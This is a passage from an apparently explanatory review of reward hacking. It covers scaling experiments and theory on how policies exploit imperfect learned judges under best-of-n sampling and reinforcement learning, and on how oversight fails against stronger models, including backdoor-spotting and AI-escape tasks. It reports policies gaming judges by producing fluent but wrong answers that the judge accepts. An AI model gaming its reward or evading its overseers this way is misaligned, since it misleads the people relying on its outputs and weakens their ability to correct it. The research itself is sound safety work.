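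*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some reference policy, such as the model before optimization. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy whose true reward is lower than the reference policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which restates the definition formally, notes that it is less strict than the earlier one. The judge of plans A, B and C passes this test. It would fail if it scored a fourth plan, D, above A, and D was worse than the reference policy's usual output. An imperfect judge can therefore be safe to optimize, provided that its errors don't put a bad plan at the top.

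### Geometric proofs of inevitability

A different kind of proof comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after small changes that are often too slight for a person to notice. Once attackers had broken a series of defenses, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* whether any classifier could avoid the problem.

Their simplest case places the data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. If we take a hemisphere and add every point within 0.1 of it, the enlarged region covers about 55% of the surface in three dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions it covers at least 99.6%, because almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the boundary of any hemisphere. Other shapes that cover at least half of the surface expand at least as much. So if a classifier assigns a label to at most half of the sphere, nearly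 every point with that label is close to a point with a different label.

In n dimensions, a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here V is the class's highest density divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the sphere. The formula doesn't depend on the classifier's size, training or intelligence, so where the assumptions hold, the bound applies however much the classifier is improved.

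But the assumptions matter a great deal. With 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, an evenly spread class gives a probability of at least 99.6%. If the class is concentrated enough that V is 1,000, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions wasn't the main cause of vulnerability in practice. Images of handwritten digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many dimensions as the small color photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard data set, but classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool. The researchers attribute this to the photographs being more varied and complex.

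*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a small part of the input space. Natural data may well be like this. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites human vision as evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable, since people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors. The paper explores another possible cause, which is that a robust classifier might exist but require too much computation to learn.

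Proofs differ in what they count as an error. By the definition that Shafahi and colleagues use, even the true standard could have adversarial examples, because a small edit can turn a barely acceptable plan into a bad one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that other proofs count only inputs that the classifier gets wrong. These proofs start from a classifier that errs somewhere and show that, in suitable high-dimensional spaces, small changes can move most inputs into the region of error. A perfect score on ordinary tests wouldn't show that a judge is robust, since *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses a result that applies even to classifiers with no ordinary test error.

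The bounds may not apply to a judge of hospital plans, because meaningful text is a tiny part of all possible text and the data may be too concentrated. The theorem for the sphere also covers only labels that take up at most half of the space. For a judge that rejects most possible texts, it would guarantee only that small edits can turn accepted plans into rejected ones, which doesn't help a policy seeking high scores. But the policy doesn't have to stay close to an existing plan, so a judge could resist every small edit and still overrate some quite different text. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability ill-posed, because the limits depend on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures a change.

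### Filters with fewer resources than the model

A result from cryptography bears more directly on matching the judge's capability to the optimizer's. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that sit outside a language model and try to block harmful material, including filters that read prompts before they reach the model. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

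This supports the idea that a judge needs resources comparable to those of the system it oversees. But the theorem shows only that some models defeat every such filter, and the researchers designed the models in their proof for that purpose. The theorem doesn't establish that an ordinary model trained against an ordinary judge would defeat it. It also doesn't imply that a filter with as much computing power as the model would succeed.

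Their second theorem, on filters that read the model's outputs, is less encouraging for matching the judge to the optimizer, because it holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. It concerns cases where harm is hard to assess because it appears only in the long run, and working it out could take far more computation than either the model or the filter has. The researchers note that the filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognize. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. A hospital plan that shortens the waiting list by discouraging patients is similar.

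This theorem, too, covers worst cases that the researchers constructed, and it assumes a filter with no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have that access. For a value judge, the theorem means that having as much computing power as the optimizer, or even more, can't guarantee safety when the true standard is much harder to compute than the judge's score.

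### Errors that exist and errors that a policy can find

None of these results shows how hard it is to find an input that fools a particular judge. Turner's argument holds only if the policy finds one. A judge with a million fooling inputs among 10^2000 texts might be safe in practice if finding any of them would take longer than the age of the universe. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty among the ways to escape their bounds, since an attack can exist but be too hard to construct.

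*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organization FAR.AI, considers what makes a main AI system likely to exploit a flawed helper model. One factor is incentive, which puts a helper that supplies the training signal at greater risk than one that inspects the main system for a purpose largely unrelated to its training. Another is the main system's ability, including the computing power it has for developing an exploit.

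A value judge used for training is exposed to exploitation by the policy, and its flaws become easier to find as the policy improves. If the judge is a copy of the policy, the policy may also be able to predict its judgments unusually well. If the judge's errors are rare, it has some protection against blind sampling, but much less against a policy that can work out where the errors are. Weaker programs have beaten very strong Go programs, so an attacker does not have to be more capable overall than its target.

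One way to make a judge harder to exploit is to look for its errors first. Christiano once described adversarial training, in which an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail and developers train the model on them, as the only serious candidate for making AI systems robust to adversarial inputs. Wei Dai objected that defenders would have to find and fix every flaw that an adversary could find, which looks hopeless if the adversary is smarter. Matching the judge's capability to the optimizer's helps, since defenders can use attackers as capable as the policy to search for the same flaws in advance, but they would still have to find nearly all of them.

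### Making attacks harder

In his proposal for security amplification, first published in 2016, Christiano accepts that any implementation of human judgment will fail on some inputs. He defines a system's security as the difficulty of finding such an input. The aim is to make a system significantly harder to attack, then repeat the process. If every round multiplied the difficulty, a modest number of rounds could make the remaining bad inputs too hard for anyone to find, even though they would still exist.

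He suggested doing this by dividing the work among many copies of the judge, so that no copy reads the whole input. One might handle a single sentence, while another decides whether a conclusion follows from two premises that other copies have summarized. An attacker who wants to fool a copy with a particular phrase or a misleading argument has to get that phrase or argument through all the steps in between, and the copies can make this harder by randomly varying their wording.

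To make this more precise, Christiano imagined a well-meaning person generating questions at random by a wide variety of methods. If µ(Q) is the probability of getting question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question that turns up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. The hope is that the simplest successful attack on one copy is more complex than the basic questions the group divides its work into. Each copy would then receive only questions simple enough to be safe, and an attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on any member.

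Some of this is testable. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano thought that some deliberate searching for weaknesses would make it feasible to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack on a careful human judge, and he would be surprised if they did. He felt fairly safe at 100 million, or about 27 bits of selection, and quite unsafe at 10^30, or about 100 bits, but he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. Picking the best of 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, is about 16 bits of selection, though reinforcement learning can go further.

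The method makes the group less capable. If no copy reads a whole French sentence, the group will translate it worse than one translator would. Some judgments, such as a person's sense that a hospital plan is humane, may not divide at all. Christiano later added that this way of dividing the work can't succeed on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

Christiano also identified a kind of attack that might survive every round. Suppose an argument persuades a judge, the judge finds a summary of its own reasoning persuasive too, and the same happens at each further level of review. More rounds would not make this argument harder to find. He wasn't sure that being persuaded by it should count as a mistake, because an argument that survives so much scrutiny may be right. A judge of reflective approval would have particular trouble with such an argument, since surviving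 scrutiny is also its main evidence that people would approve.

Even if the method works, it removes only the weaknesses that come from human judgment, and training a fast model to imitate the slow group can introduce new ones. Christiano also warned that security amplification can't directly protect a judge from the policy it is training, because that training step already depends on a judge that can oversee the policy.

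## How selection pressure magnifies a judge's errors

Almost any learned judge overrates some outputs. How much harm this does depends on how common those outputs are, how far the judge overrates them and how hard the optimizer pushes for high scores. A standard way to analyze this is to split the judge's score for an output into two parts,

score = V + X,

where V is the output's true value and X is the judge's error. Selecting for a high score selects for high V and high X at once. Depending on the pattern of errors, most of the gain can go to V or nearly all of it can go to X.

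### Ordinary noise

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 hospital plans and the city keeps the one the judge scores highest. The plans' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's errors are independent of the true values and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so a perfect judge would pick a plan worth 3.24. An imperfect judge's scores are more spread out, with standard deviation √(1 + s²), and the winning score averages 3.24 × √(1 + s²). Value and error contribute to that score in proportion to their variances, 1 and s², so dividing it by 1 + s² gives the part that is value:

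expected true value of the chosen plan = 3.24 / √(1 + s²).

If s is 1, the chosen plan is worth 2.29 on average, although its score averages 4.58. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The city still does far better than it would with a random plan, which would be worth 0 on average. With a better judge, whose s is 0.5, the chosen plan is worth 2.90 on average.

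More selection never hurts in this case, though it helps less and less. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n sampling. When s is 1, going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 raises the expected true value from 2.29 to 2.72. Halving the judge's errors while keeping 1,000 plans raises it by more.

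### Rare blind spots

Now suppose the judge scores nearly every plan exactly right, but one in 10,000 of the policy's plans is bad and gets the top score. Best-of-n sampling picks a bad plan whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

If a judge has a blind spot for one plan in 10,000, the chance that a random sample includes at least one such plan is about 1% for 100 plans and 63% for 10,000. With a tenth as many blind spots, the chance reaches 63% at 100,000 plans, so the improvement only lets the optimizer search ten times as many plans at the same risk.

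An ordinary accuracy test would favor the wrong judge. Given two random plans, the noisy judge with s = 1 ranks them correctly 75% of the time, while the judge with blind spots does so more than 99.9% of the time. A test on 1,000 plans would probably contain no blind spots. Yet a city choosing among 10,000 plans would do well with the noisy judge and would usually get a bad plan from the more accurate one.

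### The same cases in nats

The usual formula for the KL distance that best-of-n sampling covers is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their simplest example is a policy with two equally likely outputs. However many samples one draws, selection can at most make the better output certain, a distance of 0.69 nats from the original policy, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that samples are unlikely to repeat, as with long texts whose scores are all different.

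| Plans sampled | KL distance, at most (nats) | True value of the pick, ordinary noise (s = 1) | Chance of a bad pick, blind spots 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a bad pick, blind spots 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 3.10 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats. In the blind-spot case, if the bad plans all tie for the top score, the true distance stops growing at ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is the distance between the original policy and one that writes only blind spots. Making blind spots ten times rarer raises this limit by only 2.3 nats.

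### Errors with heavy tails

Errors can also have no practical size limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Very large errors are then rare, but less rare than under a light-tailed distribution such as the normal. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

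Developers often penalize KL distance from the original policy during reinforcement learning, hoping that a policy that stays close can't exploit the judge much. But Kwa and colleagues proved that when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the original in KL distance and still get an arbitrarily high average score.

The construction makes enormous scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t³, so one output in a billion from the original policy scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15 and is 0.15 nats from the original. A policy that writes outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 times gets the same increase at 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an increase of 15 would require moving at least 112 nats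 from the original. The first two policies behave almost exactly as the original does, so if true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes.

Training might not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL distance would more likely both keep growing, so they also analyzed a simpler kind of optimization, which accepts only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of the accepted outputs falls back toward the average for unselected outputs, because an extremely high score almost always comes from a very large error. If the errors are independent of true value and have thin enough tails, as normal errors do, the average true value of the accepted outputs keeps rising, and it has no upper limit if true value has none.

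The independence assumption is essential. In one of the paper's examples, a judge is exactly right about very good and very bad plans, but on plans worth between −1 and 1 it makes normal errors with standard deviation 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Still, almost all of the highest scores go to mediocre plans that were lucky. As the threshold rises, the average value of the accepted plans approaches 1, however much better the best plans are. (The paper puts this limit at 0, but plans near 1 need less luck to pass than other mediocre plans do.)

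Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on text written by a language model looked roughly normal, and a search for adversarial inputs found none with very high scores. They suspect that errors in real reward models are light-tailed but depend on true value, which would explain why the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted eventually turn down. A score between 0 and 1, like the one in the hospital example, can't have heavy tails, but the blind-spot example still works with such a score.

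### Best-of-n sampling with an imperfect judge

More recent theory covers best-of-n sampling without assuming a particular pattern of errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the judge by its mean squared error ε² on the policy's ordinary outputs. With true values between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with a given better policy is at most about

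C/n + √(n ε²).

C is large if the original policy rarely writes what the better policy would write. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain something good. The second term, the loss from exploitation, grows with n. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where best-of-n sampling loses about that much.

In the worst case, all of the judge's errors fall on about one output in n. An ε² of 0.0001 could mean that the judge overrates one plan in 100 by 0.1, or one plan in 10,000 by a full point. These two cases have the same average squared error but lead to different results under best-of-n sampling with a large n.

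Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure the judge by how often it misranks two random outputs, and find that the exploitation term is about n times this error rate. Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely, so it can magnify an error at most n-fold. They also show that best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible method for beating an ordinary output as often as possible. This aim ignores the size of the difference, so a plan that is slightly worse than usual counts the same as a disastrous one.

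They propose a variant that chooses at random among the top-scoring 1% of outputs, or some other fixed share, and so doesn't get worse as n grows. In the example where one hospital plan in 10,000 hits a blind spot, the chance of choosing such a plan stays at about 1% however many plans the policy writes. Under ordinary noise with s at 1, the chosen plan is worth about 1.88, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000. The variant protects by limiting selection pressure, so it gives up some value but doesn't require a better judge.

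Many judges probably fall between the noisy one and the one with blind spots. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups' scores are normal, correct answers have the higher mean μ_c, and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation σ_w. Small samples then favor correct answers and large samples favor wrong ones. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

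n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7, but if the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. So for this kind of error, a moderately better judge can withstand far more pressure. Yano and colleagues used several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance.

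Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true value of the highest-scoring of n plans can change as n grows. It can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that it never changes direction more than once. This holds if average true value changes direction at most once as the score increases, but not every judge meets that condition. Suppose the top 0.001% of plans by score are good, the rest of the top 0.1% are bad, the rest of the top 10% are good, and all other plans are bad. The highest-scoring of 50 plans is then good about 95% of the time, the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of a million almost always.

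Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n, written n*, needs a set of outputs with known true values. Yano and colleagues estimate n* from the scores alone. They fit two normal distributions to the scores and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. This assumes the judge is right on average, which is hard to verify for judgments about what people would approve of on reflection.

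### What reinforcement learning adds

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn a judge's blind spot and exploit it again on later requests, whereas finding it once with best-of-n sampling doesn't make finding it on the next request more likely.

Suppose each update makes blind-spot plans 10% more likely relative to the rest. If they start at one in 10,000, they make up half of the policy's output after about 97 updates. If they start at one in 100,000, this takes about 121. A judge with a tenth as many blind spots, which would have allowed a tenfold larger n, therefore delays this point by about 24 updates.

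KL distance also gives less warning of blind-spot plans from an altered policy than from best-of-n sampling. A policy that writes blind-spot plans half the time, and otherwise behaves as before, is 3.9 nats from the original policy. Best-of-n sampling reaches that distance with about 135 samples, but then has only a 1.3% chance of picking a blind-spot plan.

A KL penalty helps up to a point. If the penalty is β per nat, the ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose ordinary plans all score about the same, and plans in the judge's blind spots originally make up one in 10,000 outputs. Those plans become the majority once they score more than 9.2β higher than ordinary ones. If they originally make up one in 100,000, the threshold is 11.5β.

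A blind spot can still go unexploited if it is so rare that training never samples it. A run with 250 updates and 1,000 outputs per update draws 250,000 outputs. It would almost certainly sample a blind spot that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, but would have only about a 2.5% chance of sampling one that occurs once in 10 million. That chance rises if training shifts the policy toward outputs similar to those in the blind spot for other reasons.

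Errors without a pattern are much less dangerous, because the optimizer can't learn to exploit them. *Rate or Fate?* and *Checking the Checkers*, both from 2026, analyze judges whose mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. In *Rate or Fate?*, training drives out wrong answers if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and amplifies wrong answers if it does the reverse. *Checking the Checkers* shows that such mistakes only weaken the training signal, by a factor equal to the difference between the two acceptance rates. For a judge that accepts 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, the factor is 0.8, and training would be somewhat slower.

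Training can collapse at the same acceptance rates if the bad plans the judge accepts share a feature the policy can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a judge that accepted wrong numerical answers within a certain range of the truth. During training, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100%. Results were worse when the range lay entirely above or entirely below the correct answer, which pushed the policy to over- or underestimate. When the judge instead rewarded a particular behavior, the damage depended mainly on how common the behavior was at the start and how well it matched the true standard.

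Training can favor a trick over a good answer that scores equally well. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) traces this to the parameters that all prompts share. A trick that works on many prompts receives reinforcement from all of them, while one that works on only a few tends to die out. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared. A paragraph on public consultation would be a trick that works on many prompts, since it fits almost any hospital plan, whereas making a plan good takes different work each time.

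Experiments disagree about whether training amplifies a judge's errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring flaws in automatic checkers, which varied from task to task, and found that training did not amplify them in any of three model families. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model to judge medical answers against lists of criteria. A panel of stronger judges thought that about 39% of the criteria this judge newly credited at the start of training did not deserve credit. That share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training, and the pattern was the same for policies of three sizes. A language-model judge, such as a value judge, may have more general weaknesses than a set of task-specific checks, which may help to explain the different results.

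### How fast the judge would have to improve

Under ordinary noise, more selection is safe even if the judge doesn't improve. If the judge has blind spots, however, keeping the risk constant under best-of-n sampling requires making them rarer in proportion to n. A city that considers 10,000 plans instead of 1,000 needs a judge with a tenth as many blind spots. Each additional nat of KL distance requires reducing blind spots by a factor of about 2.7. The bound from Huang and colleagues gives the same rate for the worst case, since ε² has to fall in proportion to 1/n to keep the exploitation term from growing.

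Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reach a similar rate from the amount of data used to train the judge. In their model, the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of outputs, and the policy may move K nats from the original. The largest achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

Once optimization, K, measured in nats, exceeds about the log of the number of comparisons, M, the judge's scores no longer reliably guide further optimization, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as much data. Experiments tested this with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold judge. The highest true value reached under best-of-n sampling closely followed the predicted dependence on M. By this rule, the 500-fold increase in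 data supports only about 6 more nats of optimization. The theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about outputs they don't include, so a capable judge that generalizes well might do better than it predicts.

The judge has to improve fastest under reinforcement learning. In the example with 10% growth per update, blind spots have to become ten times rarer for every 24 updates added to the run, unless they are already too rare for training to find. A judge whose blind spots became rarer by a constant factor with each new generation of models could keep up if training runs grew by a fixed number of updates per generation, but not if they doubled in length.

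Making the judge as capable as the policy does not guarantee any of these rates. They concern how often the current policy writes outputs that the judge overrates, which depends on both models. A more capable policy may lower that frequency by writing fewer bad plans, or raise it by being better at producing plans that mislead the judge.

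## Experiments that vary the size of the judge and of the policy

To find out how much the judge and the policy each contribute to exploitation, researchers change the size of one, keep the other fixed and measure how optimization affects true quality. If matching the policy in size protected a judge, exploitation should fall sharply once the judge reaches that size.

### The first scaling curves

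Gao and colleagues established the design for these experiments in 2022. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy answered ordinary instructions, and a 6-billion-parameter gold judge picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized the policy against each one. They also used the gold judge to check true quality at every stage without paying people to label answers.

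True quality first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance, two formulas describe the gain over the original policy:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how fast optimization improves true quality at first, and β is how strongly exploitation cuts into the gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. Under best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls to zero when d is α/β, where the KL distance is four times what it was at the peak. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

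Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a steady gain in robustness on outputs unlike those in the training data. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size of reward model, so size helped only by reducing β. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the highest gain that best-of-n sampling can reach. In reinforcement learning, if α starts at twice β, the same change moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 400.

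As long as β is above zero, though, the peak remains, and enough optimization past it cancels the gain and then leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. The coefficients changed smoothly as the reward models went from a tiny fraction of the policy's size to more than twice its size, with no distinct change where the two were equal.

The size of the policy made little difference, though a larger policy might have been expected to exploit the same reward model sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the reward model overrated both by almost the same amount. However, the experiment included only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their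 curves might not hold for policies that can.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, whether their accuracy comes from more parameters or more data. They then calculated the benefit of updating the judge during reinforcement learning. If developers split a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra gain of βd log k, so going from 10 stages to 100 would only double the benefit. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same at every stage, and they did not test it.

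Later researchers extended this work to training methods without a separate reward model, tried combining several reward models to reduce exploitation, and used judges that had not been trained for the task. The reward models in the 2022 study had learned from comparisons of the policy's own answers, so they were a useful guide at first. An off-the-shelf language model asked whether an answer is correct may have blind spots that a policy can exploit from the first step. With such judges, Wang found no clear initial rise in true quality, only a growing share of wrong answers that the judge accepted.

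### The gap account

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a contest whose outcome depends on the difference in skill. One language model acts as the overseer, and another tries to get past it. From the results of many contests, the researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players, for each of the two roles. An overseer with rating E₁ beats an opponent with rating E₂ with probability

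1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Skill at a task depends on general ability, which Engels and colleagues estimated from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. On their curve, a model below a certain level of general ability can't do the task, and slightly more ability doesn't help. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability until the model has mastered the task, then levels off. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one is far more intelligent.

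The researchers fitted curves for four tasks and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about hidden roles), 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation. Guessing would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. These figures already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one.

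In this model, a judge with the same general ability as the policy doesn't necessarily have even odds against it, because overseers and their opponents have separate curves relating skill to general ability. In three of the tasks, overseers gained more skill from general ability than their opponents did, so improving both together would favor the overseer. In the backdoor task, opponents gained more. Suppose an overseer gains half a point of skill for every point of general ability, and its opponent gains a full point. If they start with equal skill and both gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%.

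The researchers prompted the models in these contests to play a role. No model trained against its overseer, so the ratings don't measure how quickly a policy would learn a judge's weaknesses over thousands of attempts. Engels and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning from human feedback as a more realistic setting for testing their framework.

The gap account extends this idea to training. It also draws on Kenton and colleagues, who argue that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and who found that exploitation sped up when they weakened their frozen judge further. But the judge account predicts the same result, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap. Researchers have to vary both models to tell the accounts apart.

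### Crossing two policies with eight judges

Wang varied both sizes, using policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 8 billion. After brief training on worked solutions to grade-school math problems, the smaller policy solved 33% of held-out problems and the larger one 61%. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and answered yes or no when asked if the final answer was right. Wang then trained the policies against the judge's scores for 150 to 250 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the original policy.

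The experiment covered 12 combinations of judge and policy (cells), with two to four runs each. The table below gives each judge's AUC before training, the number of steps until the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%, and the depth of exploitation on the same scale.

| Judge | Policy | Judge size ÷ policy size | AUC | Steps to 30% | Depth |
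|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 2.0 | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.5B | 6.6 | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama, 3B | 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 |
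| Llama, 8B | 0.5B | 16.4 | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 3.0 | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 |

The policy exploited the judge in all 12 cells, including the 11 where the judge was at least as large as the policy. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge resisted exploitation best, but the share of the smaller policy's wrong answers that it accepted still rose from 16% to 47%. The other judges ended up accepting 76% to 99% of wrong answers.

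The policies did this by writing fluent solutions that contained ordinary mistakes, rather than by using odd tricks such as a lone "{". In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge still scored it 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined individually, 127 went wrong in how they set up the problem and 54 in the arithmetic.

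Meanwhile, the policies got no better at mathematics. No cell's average accuracy on held-out problems rose by more than 3.7 percentage points at any stage, and under weak judges it fell sharply. With the smallest OLMo judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy dropped from 33% to 2%. In a control experiment, Wang kept the training recipe but based the reward on the answer key. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, while the smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance. The judges therefore seem to be why the larger policy failed to improve, but the smaller one might not have improved in such a short run under any reward.

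Exploitation was mostly shallower when the judge was better. Across the 12 cells, depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, policies exploited the larger judge less deeply, but size was a poor guide across families. Against judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy reached a depth of 0.37 with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did no better than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama judges.

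To test the gap account's prediction about speed, Wang defined the capability gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both converted to log odds, and chose two pairs of cells to compare before running the decisive experiments. The gap account predicts that exploitation should take at least as long in the cell with the larger gap. In the first pair, the smaller policy faced the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge (a gap of 2.40), and the larger policy faced the 7-billion-parameter one (a gap of 1.49). Exploitation instead reached the halfway mark after about 26 steps in the cell with the larger gap and about 90 in the other. In the second pair, with gaps of 1.76 and 0.99, it took 19 and 37 steps. Exploitation also went deeper in the cell with the larger gap in both pairs.

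### What 12 cells cannot separate

In both pairs, the cell with the larger gap also had the less accurate judge. The comparison shows that a judge's quality can outweigh the gap, but the gap may still have an effect.

The correlations are also inconclusive. AUC correlated more strongly than the gap with both depth (−0.69 against −0.30) and the time taken to reach the 30% mark (0.51 against 0.15), but given the uncertainty, the two could be equally good predictors of either. The gap is the judge's AUC in log odds plus a constant for each policy, so only the contrast between the two policies can separate the two explanations, and adding more judges doesn't change that. The 12 cells also share judges and policies, so their results are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.

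The most direct evidence comes from the four judges that faced both policies. The gap is smaller for the larger policy, so under the gap account, that policy should exploit the same judge faster. Instead, it reached the 30% mark more slowly against three of the four judges and only slightly faster against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. It reached the halfway mark against the Qwen judge much sooner, after 90 steps compared with 192 for the smaller policy. But exploitation of that judge leveled off just below halfway, so small differences in depth could produce large differences in timing. The larger policy also didn't exploit any of the four judges much more deeply.

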